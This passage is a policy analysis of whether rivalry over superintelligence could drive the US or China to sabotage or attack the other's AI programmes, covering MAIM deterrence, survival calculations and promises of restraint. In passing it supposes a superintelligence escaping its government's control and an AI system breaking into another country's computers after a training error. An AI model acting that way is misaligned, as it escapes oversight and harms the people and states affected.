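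Chinese leaders may also expect to win in the end. China Leadership Monitor lists trust that time is on China's side as a principle of Beijing's approach to the 2025 tariff war. Leaders also wanted the Chinese public to believe this, so they may not believe it themselves. If they do, they have a rising state's reason to wait. China can also retaliate without fighting, as it did in October 2025 by announcing controls on rare-earth exports. By Levy's reasoning, a state with a remedy short of war has a weaker motive for preventive war.

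Copeland recognises that his advice creates a dilemma, because open trade frightens the leader by helping the dependent state catch up, while restrictions frighten the dependent state. Responsible Statecraft reports that his answer is to deter China militarily while promising to keep trading as long as China avoids aggression. The US policy of selling China older chips and withholding the best ones is fairly close to this, although Washington seems to have adopted it mainly for commercial reasons.

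Beijing would find the promise hard to believe, however. American chip policy has changed direction several times since 2022, and Nvidia stopped shipping its licensed chips to China in November 2026 without publicly explaining why. Fearon's commitment problem usually concerns a rising state's promises, but here the leading state cannot bind its future governments to keep selling. If expectations matter as much as Copeland thinks, an unreliable supply may alarm Beijing almost as much as a ban.

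How alarmed Chinese leaders become will also depend on what they think AI can do. If they agree with Fearon, losing access to chips means slower growth and weaker conventional forces, which they can try to remedy over many years. If they agree with Aschenbrenner, losing access could mean facing an American superintelligence without one of their own.

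## Whether rivals would strike the state that leads in AI

If Chinese leaders believed that the United States would soon have superintelligence and China would not, they would expect a steeper decline than the one Germany feared in 1914. Germany expected to face a much larger Russian army by 1917, but it would still have had a strong army. A state whose rival gained a decisive strategic advantage might have no useful defence. By Copeland's reasoning, such a state should act before the gap opens. Rendall and colleagues cite Copeland's work as evidence that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage.

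The argument that rivals would attack the leader in AI needs five premises:

- The rival's leaders believe that the leading state is about to gain a decisive advantage and would use it against them.
- They can see the decisive step in time to stop it.
- An attack would delay the leader's programme for long enough to matter.
- They accept the risk of nuclear retaliation.
- Nothing milder would work, such as catching up, stealing the technology or making a deal.

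Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use a version of this argument against Americans who want to race China to superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both assumptions are true, China has a strong reason to stop an American programme by force. Anyone who doubts these assumptions has less reason to fear a war but also less reason to race.

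### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to manage this danger called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If any state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, by means ranging from hidden interference to open attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought AI projects were so easy to disrupt that the great powers already lived under this threat. They wanted to make the threat more predictable, and to combine it with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to strengthen each country's economy and armed forces.

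MAIM is meant to deter the leading state from making a bid for dominance by convincing it that rivals would wreck the attempt. If the threat works, rivals don't have to carry it out. A state starts a preventive war, by contrast, because it has given up on stopping the shift in power by other means. But fear of decline motivates both, and if the threat fails to deter, a rival has to choose between carrying it out and accepting its own decline.

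*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes this sabotage as preemption and compares it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. It would usually be preventive by Levy's definitions, because the target is building a capability rather than preparing an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival's sole possession of superintelligence would be an imminent threat to a state's existence, and that pursuing it could count as an act of war. Governments that accepted this view would find sabotage easier to justify.

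The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses that logic, because it requires each side to stay ready to strike first, when neither superpower could gain by doing so in the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two arrangements differ, and say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or even on the victim's knowing who was responsible for a strike.

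Mazarr's RAND colleague Iskander Rehman and his co-authors raised another problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja discuss. A state that stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well keep racing. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to the leader, while stopping and being sabotaged are both worth nothing. The leader should then race even with only a 5 per cent chance of escaping sabotage. But if a slower programme under joint supervision were worth 60, the leader should race only if it thought its chance of escaping was above 60 per cent.

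The threat therefore works much better if the leader has an attractive alternative. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss which AI projects they would not tolerate, try mild measures before severe ones, and develop inspections that could support an agreement. They think the threat is also useful against a state that races anyway, because that state has to spend money on protection instead of research.

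### Burdette and Demelash's four variables

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask more generally when the prospect of AGI would lead a state to attack. Their answer depends on four variables, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises in *Import AI 430* (2025).

| Variable | What increases the pressure to attack |
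|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, quickly, and expect the first state to keep them |
| How well an attack would work | AGI development depends on a few vulnerable sites |
| What an attack would cost | Leaders think they can use force without starting a general war |
| Whether conflict seems inevitable | Leaders expect the rival to attack them, or to make excessive demands, once it is stronger |

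The variables resemble Levy's conditions for preventive war. The fourth variable also covers coercive demands, so a state could have a motive to attack even without expecting an invasion. Fearon makes the same point about decline in general. The pressure to attack is lower if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because lagging states have time to catch up.

Burdette and Demelash apply the variables to three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely. They find that the leader is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than a rival is to attack to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a retitled version of the paper, reaches the same conclusion.

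One plausible reason is that a rival trying to prevent a monopoly would have to start a war on the basis of a forecast, while a state that already had AGI would know what it stood to lose and might have better weapons to protect it. But scholars disagree about how unlikely war is. Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at the low end of the range of probabilities and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end.

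### Whether rivals expect a decisive advantage

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, divides the case for MAIM into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He expects China to follow American AI closely, and he thinks an intelligence explosion would probably last long enough for Chinese officials to notice it. They would also have reason to fear a superintelligence that escaped American control, because it would be no better for China than one the United States controlled.

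Delaney also gives reasons for doubt. Influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. And even an accurate picture of American research would not show Chinese officials how its results would affect the balance of power.

Mazarr thinks that so far neither government expects a sudden, decisive shift. According to most reports he has seen, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He agrees. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and thinks scientists and manufacturers will need years to turn many of its discoveries into military power. Rendall and colleagues add that politicians with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Their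 disbelief makes preventive war less likely, although it may make them careless about losing control of AI.

These beliefs could change quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the heads of leading AI companies openly predict that AI systems will help build better ones, and that a temporary lead could become a lasting one. American politicians have also encouraged rivals to think the stakes are high. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese officials who took such statements literally would have more reason to fear an American lead.

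*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first state to develop it a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. The participants were Americans playing a game, so their recommendations are weak evidence of how Beijing would act. But the result fits Levy's view that leaders act on the shift in power they perceive.

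Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers. Telling officials how powerful AI might become lets them prepare for it, but may also make them more willing to use force. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, warns that fear of a disarming strike could lead to an attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Fearon's doubts about AI-assisted first strikes would therefore reduce the danger only if leaders shared them.

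### Whether rivals could see the decisive step

Satellites can find large data centres, but they cannot show what AI systems are running inside. A rival would need spies or stolen documents to learn how close the leader was to superintelligence. Mazarr doubts that this information would be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for when a government should act.

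Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that runs without human researchers, as a step that warrants sabotage. But companies already use AI to assist their researchers and may gradually reduce the human share of the work. Delaney notes that the leading state could also add computers and expand its training runs in small steps, none of which would seem worth a crisis.

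They answer that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have said they might respond to a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems to want to test how destructive it would have to be. This argument is reasonable for plainly hostile attacks, but a government that automates its research may not see itself as threatening anyone, so it could cross a vague line without meaning to.

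David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. But Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. If Abecassis is right, rivals would have to act on earlier and weaker evidence, and would be more likely to be mistaken.

False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that the leader has begun a recursion. The rival's spies would detect a real one 90 per cent of the time, but they would also wrongly report one in 10 per cent of the years when none was happening. Only about a third of alarms would be genuine (0.045 out of 0.14), so a rival that attacked at every alarm would usually do so by mistake. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" for this reason.

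In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the uncertain period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer, because states would share an understanding of what the technology could do. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Openness would reduce false alarms at any pace, but it would also make a real alarm more convincing, so it helps most if the leader has nothing alarming to reveal.

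### How much time sabotage would buy

Hendrycks and Khoja believe sabotage could substantially set back a leading AI programme, because such a programme depends on enormous facilities and on supply chains that states could interrupt for months or years. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could destroy the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Both views may be right, since a rival could delay a programme without destroying it.

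How much a rival gains from delaying the leader depends on how far behind it is. If China were six months behind the United States, a six-month delay to the American programme would let China catch up, provided it kept working at the same pace. If the United States then delayed the Chinese programme by six months, the original gap would return. A six-month delay would close only a quarter of a two-year gap, so a country that far behind would have to repeat the sabotage or attack much more severely to catch up.

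The leader can make its programme harder to stop. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing, protecting and duplicating data centres so that AGI development does not rely on a few sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" combines resilience with promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI programmes.

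Resilience makes an attack less useful, but it could also alarm a rival that fears domination. The rival might want to attack before the new protections were finished, because they would take away its means of stopping the leader. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Delaney notes that people who prefer MAIM to an American race would accept weaker security so that rivals could see more of the projects and harm them by less violent means.

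The choice between these policies depends on what rivals believe. If Mazarr is right that they expect gradual change, they have little reason to attack while the leader builds its defences, and resilience is the better policy. If they expect a sudden leap to superintelligence, they could attack before the defences are finished.

### The risk of nuclear retaliation

Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrents would survive superintelligence weakens the case for attacking the leader. If he is right, China could fall far behind in AI and still threaten unacceptable damage to anyone who invaded it. It would be in roughly the position of the Soviet Union in the 1980s, which was declining but safe from conquest.

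Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reach a similar conclusion in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. They think even a 95 per cent effective first strike would be a huge gamble, although they accept that very rapid AI progress could open periods of vulnerability.

If Fearon is wrong, the rival has a much stronger motive to act, but it would still have to attack while the leader's nuclear weapons worked as well as ever.

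Limited sabotage carries less risk. Delaney observes that states already carry out cyberattacks on one another without going to war, whereas an open attack on another great power's civilian AI projects would break with normal practice. He thinks China is much more likely to use the milder forms of sabotage. Overall, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China, if it expected to lose its power, would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war.

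Multiplying Delaney's three estimates gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as its supporters expect. They also give about a 17 per cent chance that China would sabotage the American programme and the United States would refuse to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Not all of these confrontations would end in war, but this is much more alarming than Burdette and Demelash's conclusion. Delaney's numbers are personal judgments, and he notes that the claims affect one another, since China would be less likely to act if it expected the United States to escalate.

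### Catching up, theft and agreement

A rival that expects to catch up has less reason to attack. Delaney thinks Chinese leaders may be confident that they can follow close behind, especially if progress is fairly slow or China can obtain copies of American models. Rendall and colleagues cite other analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. But running a copied model still requires computers, and China has far fewer of the best chips.

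Better security against theft would protect the leading state's advantage, but it could also convince a rival that the rival had no peaceful way to keep up. By Levy's reasoning, this would give the rival a stronger preventive motive. The leading state might still want to stop theft, since stolen copies of its AI could reach terrorists or be used to attack it.

Russia might be more likely than China to strike the leading state. It has a nuclear arsenal comparable to the American one but a weak AI industry, so it has little hope of catching up by itself. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting rival projects or stealing their models. But if Fearon is right, Russia could still rely on its nuclear weapons, and war would attract its leaders only if they feared that AI would soon make those weapons useless.

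Delaney argues that if China feared superintelligence enough to sabotage the American programme, it would probably accept limits on its own programme in return for American limits. If it sabotaged American research while continuing its own, Washington would suspect that it wanted to win the race and would be more likely to escalate. China's willingness to accept equal limits would be useful evidence of its motives.

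These alternatives are the main reason to doubt that China would attack today. China is not far behind on the available tests, it still has some access to advanced chips, and its leaders seem to think they have time. According to Rendall and colleagues, China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

### The second-ranked state in a bipolar contest

In Copeland's theory, a weaker state can attack in a bipolar system, because no third power can profit from the war. This makes an attack by China easier to imagine. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the AI race as a contest between two main actors, the United States and China.

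China and the United States lead in AI, but they are not the only major nuclear powers, and Russia could gain a great deal from a war that ruined them both. Nuclear weapons also undermine Copeland's rule more directly, because a second-ranked state that once had some chance of defeating its rival and surviving would probably be destroyed in an all-out nuclear war, even if it fought well.

Copeland's survival calculation shows the danger that remains. The table below uses invented numbers and assumes that nuclear war always destroys the rival. Limited sabotage reduces the leader's chance of gaining a decisive advantage by a fifth and carries a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war. An open attack halves the leader's chance but carries a 30 per cent risk of nuclear war.

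| Chance the leader gains a decisive advantage | Chance it then destroys the rival | Rival's survival if it does nothing | With sabotage | With an open attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

A sceptical rival does nothing, a worried one uses sabotage, and only one that is nearly certain it will be destroyed attacks openly. Sabotage remains the best choice over most of the range between the second and third rows. The theory therefore gives much more reason to expect hostile acts and crises than a deliberate war.

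A crisis could start over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Chinese leaders who feared an American lead in AI might take more risks there, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. AI could also make such a crisis harder to control. Officials who had to absorb large amounts of machine-generated data would have less time to think. One side might stand firm without knowing that the other had broken into its computers. A weaker state might let machines make some decisions about launching nuclear weapons because it feared losing them in a first strike, and Brundage warns that such a state could feel compelled to strike first.

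The first shot in such a war might be preemptive even though fear of decline had helped cause the crisis. Attacks on AI facilities might then follow for military reasons, and Delaney notes that they would seem much less extraordinary if American and Chinese forces were already fighting over Taiwan. As with Israel's war against Egypt in 1956, historians would have to separate several causes, of which fear of AI would be only one.

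### Whether the leader can promise restraint

In February 2026 Patell and Guest proposed that the United States try to reassure its rivals by demonstrating restraint. It would commit not to threaten their survival, even if it acquired AI that made this easy. They argue that Americans would benefit because a preventive war would be extremely damaging even for the winner. The proposal has some precedent, since the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces to preserve stability rather than to maximize its chance of winning.

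The difficulty is the commitment problem, which Patell and Guest divide into two parts. The *power shift problem* is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may be trivial once superintelligence has transformed its economy and armed forces. The *type shift problem* is that intentions change. An aggressive government may replace a peaceful one, or the peaceful government's members may become more ambitious when domination becomes possible. Rivals have no past behaviour to go by, because no government has ever had that much power.

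A government can usually make a promise more credible by making it public, so that voters and foreign governments will punish it for breaking its word. This works poorly if the United States leads in AI, because American voters might not object to a broken promise that seemed to benefit their country, and foreign governments could do little to punish a state that dominated them. An aggressive government would therefore make the same promise as a peaceful one and wait for a chance to break it. Hendrycks and Khoja think American assurances would not reassure Russia, for example.

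Patell and Guest also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy a rival's sovereignty. These could in principle solve the power shift problem because they do not depend on later punishment. Other measures include writing respect for foreign sovereignty into the rules governing AI models' behavior, limiting what the hardware can do, and changing who in government may use powerful systems and how. Delaney suggests a stricter version, in which the AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such strict limits.

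China would also have to verify that the American armed forces were using the restricted model, and that nobody could retrain it. Inspectors who could establish this might learn a lot about the system, which gives the United States a reason to refuse them. An agreement would also have to cover the private companies that build most American AI, or it would not reassure China much. Patell and Guest cite a finding from research on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, that Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

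A promise of restraint can be useful even if rivals only partly believe it. Rivals may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will gain that advantage, or that it would use it to destroy them. If China thought each of these had a 50 per cent chance, it would put the overall danger at 12.5 per cent. A promise that halved the chance of the United States using its advantage to destroy China would reduce the danger to about 6 per cent. Rivals might also expect the American advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise would need to hold only until they caught up.

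Even the frightened rival in the last row of the earlier table could be partly reassured. If it put the chance that the leader would destroy it at 70 per cent instead of 90, its chance of survival would be 0.49 with sabotage and 0.48 with an open attack, so it should no longer start a war. But it would still prefer sabotage to doing nothing until its estimate fell to about 10 per cent. Restraint is therefore more likely to prevent war than to end sabotage.

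### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Their next exchange was due by November.

The incident channel could reduce the danger of crises. If an error in training led one country's AI system to break into important computers in the other, the victim might suspect sabotage, and a prompt explanation could stop it from retaliating. But its leaders would have to believe the explanation, and they might doubt it because a government that had ordered the intrusion would say the same thing.

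A dialogue alone cannot remove the preventive motive, because it doesn't change how strong either country will become or stop either from breaking its word. But it could lead to agreements that do more. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think traditional arms control suits AI badly, because civilian and military systems are so alike that inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by using different hardware. Inspectors would then have a narrower set of systems to check. This would help less if rivals mainly feared a civilian company's superintelligence, which a government could later take over for military use.

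Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States improve AI safety, alone and with other countries, and avoid provoking a race that China has not fully joined. Talks are more likely to succeed while Chinese leaders still think they can catch up. If talks began only once an intelligence explosion was visibly under way, China would have less to gain from a promise and much less time to verify it.
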